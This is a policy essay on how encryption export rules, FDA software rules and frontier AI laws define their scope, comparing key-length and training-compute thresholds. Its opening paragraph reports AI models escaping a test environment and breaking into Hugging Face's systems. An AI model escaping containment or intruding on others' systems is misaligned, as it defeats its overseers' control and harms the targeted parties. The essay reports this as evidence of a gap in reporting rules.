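# How regulators defined the scope of encryption and medical software rules, and what frontier AI rules can learn

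## What a rule's scope must do, and the three sets of rules compared

A rule's scope determines which products, acts or firms it covers. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A California law already in place, SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. In August an official of the state's emergency services office told legislators that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

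The gap lay in the definition of an incident. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts an event only if it has killed or injured someone, caused harm on a catastrophic scale, or involved a model deceiving its developer. A single law can therefore have several scope definitions, and a case has to satisfy all of them. SB 53 has one for the model, one for the developer and one for the incident. Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) instead divides scope into what a rule covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when. Most of the trouble in the history of software rules concerns what they cover and whom they bind.

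Lawmakers want to prevent harm, but they can't easily define a rule's scope by harm, because when a company releases a product, nobody can observe whether a buyer will use it to build a weapon. Drafters therefore use a proxy, a trait that people can measure and that tends to accompany the danger. Encryption rules once used key length as a proxy for whether intelligence agencies could read a message, and AI rules now use the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy for what a model can do.

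A definition based on a proxy can be over-inclusive, covering cases that need no regulation given the rule's objective, or under-inclusive, leaving out cases it should cover. In the following invented example, reducing one error increases the other. Suppose 100 AI models exist and 10 of them could give real help to an attacker. The regulator cannot easily tell which 10, so it draws a line at a certain amount of training compute. Fifteen models lie above the line, 8 dangerous and 7 harmless, so the rule leaves out 2 dangerous ones. If the regulator raises the line, the rule covers only 4 dangerous models and 1 harmless one, and leaves out 6 dangerous ones. If the regulator lowers the line far enough to cover all 10 dangerous models, the rule also covers 30 harmless ones.

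The best line depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *c* be the harm from burdening a harmless model and *m* the harm from missing a dangerous one. The total harm is 30*c* for the low line, 7*c* + 2*m* for the middle line and *c* + 6*m* for the high line. The low line therefore does the least harm when a miss is more than 11.5 times as bad as a needless burden, and the high line does the least when a miss is less than 1.5 times as bad. The right scope also depends on what the rule demands, because a rule that requires only a short public report can reasonably cover more harmless products than one that requires a licence. A line can also become outdated. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a third of the compute, some dangerous models that the middle line would have caught will fall below it.

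SB 1047 was a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, critics of the bill argued that a fixed threshold might both cover routine development and miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

Whether an omission counts as an error depends on the rule's purpose. California's emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair point, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Given that purpose, the law looks plainly under-inclusive in leaving out a break-in that no human had ordered.

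### What makes a definition good

A rule's scope should be accurate, with few cases wrongly included or wrongly left out. Schuett grounds this requirement in the European Union's principle of proportionality, which bars measures that go beyond what their objectives require. An over-inclusive definition may therefore be open to legal challenge as well as wasteful, while an under-inclusive one fails to achieve the rule's purpose.

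The law also requires clarity. In the United States, a statute can be void for vagueness if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning, and EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty. Schuett uses these requirements to argue that lawmakers should not define scope by the term "artificial intelligence". The usual definitions cover game-playing programs that need no regulation, and many of them rely on a comparison with human intelligence, which is itself in dispute. SB 53 supports Schuett's argument. Its definition of an AI model is broad enough to include a spam filter, so the statute relies on further conditions to narrow its scope.

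A definition should also be easy to check. For Schuett, it is enough that people can apply it with little effort, using information they typically have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested around the time of the SB 1047 veto, says outsiders should also be able to verify the result. It cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that many firms may do nothing if they alone decide whether a rule covers them. Outsiders can check some common proxies more easily than others. They can rerun a test of a model's abilities, and a data centre's operator may be able to confirm how much compute a developer used, but people outside the company may have no way to see the size of a training data set.

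The same report adds a criterion that Schuett's list lacks, which is when anyone can first tell whether a rule applies. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it has test results only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A rule that takes effect at a certain number of users can hardly govern how the developer chooses its training data, because the developer finishes that work before it learns that the rule applies.

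Neither source lists resistance to evasion as a separate criterion, but the history of the encryption and medical software rules suggests that it should be one. It depends partly on outside verification and partly on how much a firm must change to escape the rule. A firm can easily reword a product's advertising, but a developer would lose a lot by giving up a large training run, unless it could get the same result another way, such as by training a small model on a bigger model's outputs.

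The two sources give different advice on the remaining criterion, which is how a definition should handle change. Schuett wants definitions built from elements that are unlikely to change in the foreseeable future. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that any single metric will last in AI, and recommend that lawmakers keep the ability to update the threshold and, if necessary, replace the metric.

No proxy does well on every criterion. Schuett assessed definitions of scope by technical method, by application and by capability, and rated all three precise, understandable and practicable. Only definitions by application avoided over-inclusion, and none avoided under-inclusion. The precision rating for capabilities calls for some caution, because Schuett's examples are mostly yes-or-no matters, such as whether a machine can physically move things. A model's hacking skill is a matter of degree, and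 Bommasani and colleagues consider it an open question which risk evaluations are trustworthy.

### Who makes the rules, and what they cost

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In American usage, a regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes under a power granted by statute. (An EU "regulation" is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state.) Guidance is an agency's published explanation of how it interprets the rules or plans to enforce them. It does not bind firms or courts, but firms tend to follow it because the same agency decides whom to pursue. These differences determine who can fix a bad definition and how quickly. An agency can replace guidance with relatively little procedure and can amend its own regulations, but only the legislature can change a definition in a statute.

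Encryption falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are written and enforced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The EAR govern exports of goods, software and technology, including items with both civil and military uses. BIS lists the items it controls most closely and gives each entry a code, the Export Control Classification Number. The main codes for encryption are 5A002 for hardware and 5D002 for software. Much of the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states have agreed on a common list of sensitive items since 1996. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member has to write the list into its own law. An exporter of a listed item needs either a licence for the destination or an exception, and the exceptions for encryption can require a technical submission to BIS and regular reports.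 Wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical products in the United States, and its authority over medical software depends on Congress's definition of a device. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is, broadly, a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Software can meet that definition without any hardware, and regulators then call it software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most low-risk products need no review before sale. Makers of moderate-risk products usually have to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, and the riskiest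 products need full approval, generally with clinical evidence. Makers must also report certain malfunctions that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, whereas SB 53 has no general duty of that kind.

The rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, are much younger. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report when releasing it. The developer must also notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and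 comply with it. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standard for these disclosures. Penalties are at most $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a company of that size, the direct cost of being covered is therefore small compared with the cost of being refused an export licence or having a medical product kept off the market.

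New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act has largely the same scope, but it exempts universities doing research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. The EU's AI Act goes further than any of them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure, and it lets regulators designate smaller models individually. Developers of these models must assess and reduce a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The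 US federal government has only a voluntary arrangement, under which companies can give it access to models before release.

### The kinds of test

Across the three regimes lawmakers and agencies have relied on seven kinds of test.

| Test | What an official has to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Whether a measured quantity passes a line | The length of an encryption key; operations used in training |
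| Function | What the product mainly does | Whether encryption is a product's main job or a supporting feature |
| Capability | What the product can do when someone tests it | Whether a model can find and exploit software flaws |
| Availability | Who can obtain it | Software on general sale; published code |
| Intended use | What purpose the maker gives it | An app that its maker offers for detecting a disease |
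| Human review | Whether a person can check the output before acting on it | Software that shows a doctor the basis for its recommendation |
| The developer | Who makes it | Annual revenue above $500 million |

Most rules combine several of these conditions. Schuett recommends this, giving the example of a rule that covers only facial recognition for law enforcement based on one particular training method. SB 53 uses both compute and revenue to determine who has its heavier duties, and it requires a release report only when a developer makes a model available to others. Each added condition excludes some harmless cases but can also exclude dangerous ones.

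## Key length as the limit on exported encryption

During the 1990s the United States relied largely on key length to decide which encryption products American firms could freely sell abroad. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, that an encryption program combines with a message to scramble it. The early limits applied to symmetric encryption, in which the sender and the recipient share one key. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key until one produces readable text, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack.

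Each bit added to an encryption key can be 0 or 1, so it doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and ten extra bits multiply the attacker's work by 1,024. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Software makers therefore had almost no engineering reason to choose the weaker key.

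Key length is an imperfect proxy for what intelligence agencies, above all the US National Security Agency (NSA), could read. A well-equipped agency can read any message encrypted with a short key, but a long key does not guarantee secrecy, because a flaw in the algorithm or careless programming may let an attacker read the message without trying every possible key.

### From 40 bits to no limit

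Before 1992 the rules specified no key length. The government classed cryptography as a weapon, and according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the NSA used that classification to block nearly all cryptography exports, including antivirus software. On 17 July 1992 the Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* reported at the time that under the agreement, the State Department would let firms export mass-market programs that used either of two algorithms, RC2 and RC4, with keys of up to 40 bits.

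The key-length limit helped only firms that used those two algorithms, both owned by RSA Data Security. The computer maker NeXT had its own encryption method, which Garfinkel thought it was unlikely ever to be able to export. The State Department also kept refusing to allow exports of mass-market software that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit algorithm that the US government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, IBM designed the original cipher with a 128-bit key and reportedly shortened it after discussions with the NSA.

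In October 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it would move commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons rules to the Commerce Department. From 30 December, firms could export 56-bit products, but only if they promised to develop "key recovery" within two years. Under key recovery, a third party keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. So for two years the government could allow one company's 56-bit program and refuse another's identical program because only the first company had promised to develop key recovery.

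In May 1997 the Commerce Department offered banks better terms, saying it would approve products of any key length designed specifically for financial transactions after one review. In 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products and let firms export them almost everywhere. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* describes a one-time technical review followed by twice-yearly reports on who had received products outside the mass market.

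In December 1998, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a different limit, agreeing to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. This tightened controls for some countries. The Congressional Research Service notes that the arrangement's earlier General Software Note had not restricted mass-market encryption software.

The United States abandoned the ceiling soon afterwards. Commerce Department rules issued on 14 January 2000 let firms export encryption of any key length to most non-government buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries that Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism. Firms could also export retail products to government buyers. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the lighter mass-market treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits, subject to a 30-day review.

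Faster computers alone cannot explain these changes. By the usual rule of thumb, the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, so for the same money an attacker could search keys about five bits longer in January 2000 than in July 1992. An agency that wanted only to keep foreign messages as readable as in 1992 could have raised the limit from 40 bits to 45. The government instead raised it to 56 bits, which takes 65,536 times as long to search as 40 bits, and then removed the limit. It was making concessions to industry, and for a time it tried to get key recovery in exchange.

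### How long a search takes

The time needed to try every key is 2^*n* divided by the number of keys the attacker can test each second. The table uses 9 × 10^10 keys a second, roughly the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built in 1998. On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Average time to find the key |
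|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years | 6 × 10^19 years |

Attackers had shown the weakness of 40-bit keys well before that machine existed. In 1995 two French graduate students took a few days to recover a 40-bit key from Netscape, then the leading web browser. They used idle computers at the École Polytechnique in Paris, and Blaze and colleagues report that it cost them and their school nothing.

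DES took longer. RSA Data Security offered prizes for finding DES keys, and volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet won the first in June 1997 after searching only a quarter of the possible keys. Early in 1998 a second effort took 39 days and searched 85 per cent of the keys, according to Diffie (1998). It averaged about 18 billion keys a second. EFF's machine, which EFF said cost under $250,000, won the next contest in July 1998. It tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key in 56 hours, so it too searched only about a quarter of the possible keys. In January 1999 the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together found a DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, as EFF's *Cracking DES* records.

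The 1998 machine mattered more than the volunteer efforts because a spy could use a machine like it. When EFF announced its result, Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, observed that nobody can hide a vast internet collaboration, so nobody can use one against real secret messages. But one government or company can run a box of chips without telling anyone. EFF had built the machine to answer American officials who said that breaking one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar computer networks.

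Cryptographers had forecast most of this. In January 1996, Blaze and six colleagues estimated how much time and money different attackers would need to find a key. A hobbyist with one $400 programmable chip would need 5 hours on average to find a 40-bit key, at a cost of about eight cents. The same chip would take 38 years to find a 56-bit key, but a company with $300,000 could do it in 19 days using off-the-shelf chips, or in 3 hours using custom ones. An intelligence agency with $300 million could find one in 12 seconds.

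*The Twofish Encryption Algorithm* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) reports that EFF's machine, which used custom chips, took 4.5 days on average to find a key. That is about 36 times as long as the estimate for a slightly larger budget. Design costs explain part of the gap. Rambus, the chip company that later bought the firm behind the machine's design, says most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

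The 1996 group recommended at least 75 bits against the best-funded attackers of the day. Because secrets often have to last, they added about 14 bits to allow for 20 years of computing power doubling every 18 months, and advised at least 90 bits for new systems. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members wanted the export limits removed, had paid for the meeting behind the paper. Anyone can check the arithmetic, though, and the later contests support the paper's main conclusion. By 1996 a 40-bit key gave no real protection even against a student, so the limit exposed foreign customers to criminals and business rivals as well as to the NSA.

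### How firms worked around the number

The simplest way to comply was to make two products. Netscape and Microsoft offered browsers with 128-bit encryption to customers in the United States and Canada, and an international edition limited to 40 bits to everyone else. This took extra work, and American firms complained that developing separate products for each market was impracticable while foreign competitors could sell one strong product everywhere.

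After the 1997 concession for banks, both companies included strong encryption in the international editions of their browsers but kept it locked by default. The browser normally used 40-bit keys. It switched to 128-bit keys when it connected to a website that held a special digital certificate, which at first only approved financial institutions could get. Key length was no longer fixed for the product but depended on the website, so a customer in Germany could have strong encryption with a bank and weak encryption with a bookshop in the same browser.

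Export officials later wrote rules for this kind of lock. The main encryption entry, 5A002, as it appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019), covers products whose strong encryption is already usable or can be switched on without a secure mechanism. If a secure mechanism keeps the encryption locked, that part of the entry does not cover the product, but another part covers the means of unlocking it.

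The 1996 international edition of Lotus Notes, an email and document system that many companies and governments used, had 64-bit keys. The program encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the NSA could read them and attached the result to each message. The NSA therefore had to search only the remaining 40 bits, while every other attacker had to search all 64. At the speed in the table, the NSA's search would take 12 seconds and anyone else's would take six and a half years. The arrangement protected customers from criminals much better than an ordinary 40-bit product did, and it preserved the access the US government wanted. It was unpopular abroad. In 1997 Swedish newspapers reported that the country's parliament and tax authority relied on the product, and many users there had not known about the NSA's share of the key.

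Skilled users could also combine weak components into strong encryption, which a limit on each component's key length does not prevent. Blaze and colleagues describe triple DES, in which a program encrypts a message with DES three times using three different keys. Anyone with a DES component that accepted arbitrary data could do this, and a machine like EFF's could not come close to breaking the result.

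### The attacks of 2015

Traces of the weak editions remained in software long after the law changed. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which encryption method to use. Server software of the 1990s included "export-grade" methods so that it could work with international browsers. These methods used short symmetric keys and short public keys, the latter typically 512 bits. Public-key (or asymmetric) encryption uses two related keys, one of which the owner publishes. It needs much longer keys than symmetric encryption because attackers have better methods than guessing the key. They can break RSA, the most common system, by finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key.

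After January 2000 hardly anyone needed the export methods, but many administrators never turned them off. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening request so that it asked for an export-grade key. If the server still supported the old method, it sent a 512-bit key, and because of a bug many browsers accepted the key although they had never asked for one. The attacker then factored the key in several hours, using about $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same temporary key until someone restarted them, so factoring one key could expose many connections. At first more than a third of secure websites with valid certificates supported the old method, including the NSA's public site.

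That May, an overlapping group of researchers published Logjam, which did the same to Diffie-Hellman, another public-key method. This time the weakness was in the design of the protocol, so browsers without the FREAK bug were vulnerable too. Most of the affected servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable.

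The people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whose encryption the export limit was never meant to weaken. Poor maintenance was partly to blame, since administrators had had 15 years to delete the old methods. But those methods existed because the rule had led firms to build a deliberately weak mode into software used worldwide.

### The case for the limit, and what it achieved

The government cited national security, foreign policy and law enforcement as reasons to control strong encryption. It accepted that foreign firms also sold strong products, but argued that its responsibilities meant it should not help encryption spread. Industry and privacy groups replied that the limit sent business to foreign firms and left honest users abroad without good protection. Foreign armies and careful criminals could already buy encryption from foreign firms, since 281 foreign products used DES by December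 1997, according to a survey that EFF cites.

That objection is strong if the rule was meant to keep encryption from determined adversaries, but weaker if it was meant to keep most ordinary traffic readable, since most people keep their software's default settings and American firms made the most popular software. If that was the purpose, the limit probably worked for several years. International versions of browsers offered most users 40-bit encryption, and the NSA could easily read that traffic if it collected it. An article from CEPA, a think tank, quotes the verdict that there was "little evidence" that the controls met their goals. There is little public evidence either way, because intelligence agencies don't disclose which messages they have read.

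The 40-bit limit had a more certain benefit for exporters. Before 1992 a firm had to ask officials about each product and could expect a refusal. Afterwards an engineer could check a product's design against the rule before shipping it, and an outsider could usually confirm the answer. Few scope definitions are clearer or easier to check. Key length could still be measured exactly in later years, but a 40-bit key came to give much less protection. In 1992, according to an engineer whom Garfinkel quoted, a few hundred workstations could read a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in a day. Three and a half years later, a $400 chip could do so in an afternoon.

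### The lines in the control text now

The numbers survive in 5A002, though they no longer mark a ceiling. Under the 2019 text, the entry applies to encryption that protects the confidentiality of data if it uses any of the following:

- a symmetric key longer than 56 bits
- a public key longer than 512 bits, for systems based on factoring or on ordinary Diffie-Hellman
- a key longer than 112 bits, for most other Diffie-Hellman systems, chiefly those that use elliptic curves.

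The 56-bit limit for symmetric keys and the 112-bit limit for elliptic-curve keys represent roughly the same level of security. The best general attack on an elliptic curve takes about the square root of the number of possible keys, and the square root of 2^112 is 2^56. A *Commerce Control List* text from 2001 has the same three figures. Ordinary phones and browsers now use symmetric keys of 128 or 256 bits, so the limits cover nearly everything that encrypts data. Officials therefore rely on other tests, such as a product's main function or its mass-market status, to decide which items need close attention.

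Even when key length served only as a floor, regulators had to revise the rules as the mathematics changed. A large quantum computer could break the public-key systems on the list, so cryptographers have developed "post-quantum" methods that rest on different problems. By 2019 some commercial products used these methods, but no Wassenaar control covered them. The old text applied to anything over 56 bits "or equivalent", but experts had not settled how to compare the strength of post-quantum and older methods, so exporters could not tell what was equivalent. The Bureau of Industry and Security deleted the phrase and listed three families of post-quantum methods with no minimum key length: those based on lattices, on maps between certain elliptic curves, and on decoding random codes.

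The gap was probably small in practice, since a product that uses a post-quantum method to agree on a key normally then encrypts the data with a symmetric key much longer than 56 bits. Even after the repair, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page, *Key Length*, still quotes the deleted phrase and omits the post-quantum methods.

Naming methods creates a different problem from counting bits, because a rule can keep covering a method after it has been broken. The 2019 text lists Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation, from the elliptic-curve family, as an example. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on a single ordinary processor core. The 2019 wording would still cover a product that used it to protect data, although the method no longer keeps data secret.

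## Training compute as the test for a frontier model

The first rules for frontier AI also depend on a number that engineers can calculate, training compute. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer has it predict each next word in trillions of words of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP).

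### The lines and what they count

| Rule | Line | What counts towards it | What follows for a model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10^23 | Training compute, for a model that can produce text, speech, or images or video from text | The Commission will usually treat it as a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Work to improve the model before release, including pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning | A presumption of systemic risk |
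| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Integer or floating-point operations used in training | Reports to the federal government |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | 10^26 | Operations used in training | An export licence for the parameters of a closed model |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | The original run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | A report at release and a duty to report critical incidents |
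| New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law of 2026 | 10^26 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California, plus audits in Illinois |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses general text. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good answers or finished tasks. Synthetic data is training data that another model produced.

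Two of these rules are no longer in force. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, days before firms had to comply. The Diffusion Rule had put model parameters on the same control list as encryption, and it used a compute threshold in the way the encryption entry uses key length.

The surviving thresholds differ in legal force. A developer that crosses the EU's 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The EU's 10^23 threshold is only guidance. In California the threshold is part of the legal definition, so a developer above it cannot argue for an exemption, and the state cannot add a smaller model. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update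 the definition of a large developer to keep pace with the technology. By September, the bill's backers had removed that power and excluded models below the compute threshold to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

### The case for compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for these cutoffs in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that the harm a general-purpose model can do depends on its capabilities, which increase with training compute. Developers can calculate compute before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Large amounts are also expensive enough that a high cutoff exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter. Exceeding the cutoff should trigger a notification and closer examination, and the results should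 determine which precautions the developer has to take.

Each of those premises is an empirical matter, and they have not held up equally well.

### Measuring compute, and knowing it in advance

One way to calculate compute is to count the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the operations each can perform in a second, by the share of that speed the run actually achieves (its utilisation), and by the number of seconds. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

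10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

This training run used slightly more compute than the EU threshold and about a tenth of California's. The same machines would need 289 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The other way to estimate training compute is to count the arithmetic operations training requires. Each token (a word or piece of a word) takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the corrections to the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure Meta published.

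Training compute can therefore be measured, though less exactly than a key length. If the 10,000 chips had run at 38 per cent utilisation, the total would have been 9.8 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent, so the true figure for the example run could be anywhere from 7.3 × 10^24 to 1.35 × 10^25.

The definition of an "operation" makes a bigger difference. Chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers or, faster but less precisely, on 8-bit ones. A typical chip does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second, so the example run could count as 2 × 10^25 operations with no more hardware or electricity. None of the rules in the table adjusts for this, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did when it set export limits on AI chips, by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Legislators could use the same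 formula.

Training compute is harder for outsiders to check in practice than in theory. The largest developers keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, and independent estimates can be far off. In a thread that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating that the first training run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26, Nesov halved the estimate of the hardware involved and guessed that Anthropic had used 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic. An outsider relying on the original estimate would have wrongly placed those models above California's threshold.

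Developers know their pretraining compute in advance because they have to reserve the chips. SB 53 relies on this by covering anyone who has started training a model and intends to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Compute added after pretraining is harder to predict. Developers used to use little compute for reinforcement learning, but in July 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much on that stage for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Companies also keep training the same model and release it under new version numbers, and California counts the compute cumulatively across those versions. For example, a model might use 7 × 10^25 operations in pretraining, 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, and another 2 × 10^25 in further pretraining a few months later. The last version would pass the threshold at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, though nobody planned a run of that size and the previous version,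 probably not much weaker, was outside the law.

### Whether compute tracks capability

Most of the argument depends on this premise, which comes from work on "scaling laws", above all by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Their *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase. The result assumes that the developer keeps the same method and enlarges the model and its data in proportion. It also concerns prediction error, not skill at hacking or biology.

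In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. One of Hooker's examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024), which outperformed Falcon 180B, a far larger open model from 2023. By the six-operations rule, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute to train. At the time, Hooker led research at Cohere, which competed with much bigger developers, but anyone can check the comparison.

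*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI, used results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The uncertainty is wide, from five months to fourteen.

A later case fits the estimate. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher than the original GPT-4 on standard tests. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, close to what a halving every eight months predicts for the 21 months between the two releases. It is also about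 a third of the EU's threshold.

For several years, training compute roughly ranked the models of any one moment by capability, but it can get the order wrong even among one company's models from the same year. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. Yet Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute, because it got more from reinforcement learning than it would have from a bigger pretraining run.

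Developers can also put compute into running a model instead of training it. In December 2024 the ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on it with an ordinary amount of computing and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much per question. Both runs used the same parameters, so the training compute was the same. A threshold based on training compute does not reflect this difference, and a well-funded user can get more out of a model than its training compute suggests.

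A general compute threshold can also miss specialised models. ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's 2024 protein model, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, about a hundredth of the general American threshold. The 2023 order would have covered it through a separate threshold for biological data, but California's law has no such threshold.

### Cost, and the number of models covered

A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, takes about 69 million hours to reach 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, while reaching 10^25 costs about $14 million. The American threshold of 10^26 therefore spares small firms. The EU threshold of 10^25 spares universities and most companies, but a well-funded start-up could cross it, which is one reason American legislators who consider a lower threshold pair it with a revenue test.

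These costs fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold covers more developers each year. When President Biden signed the 2023 order, no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25, the EU threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Many of these models will be old or unremarkable by then.

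A training compute threshold can become more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive at the same time. Rising budgets push ordinary models over it, while better methods let strong models stay under it.

### The Claude models below the line

Strong evidence of the second problem came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's Claude models. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some had used far less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training data the same day, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training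 with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same figure to Kaplan.

According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. California also counts those stages, so the figure can be compared directly with the threshold in SB 53. Although the law was plainly written for companies like Anthropic, it did not require a release report for most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. The largest may be exceptions, since Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most powerful models, the Mythos and Fable models, having used more than 10^26 operations.

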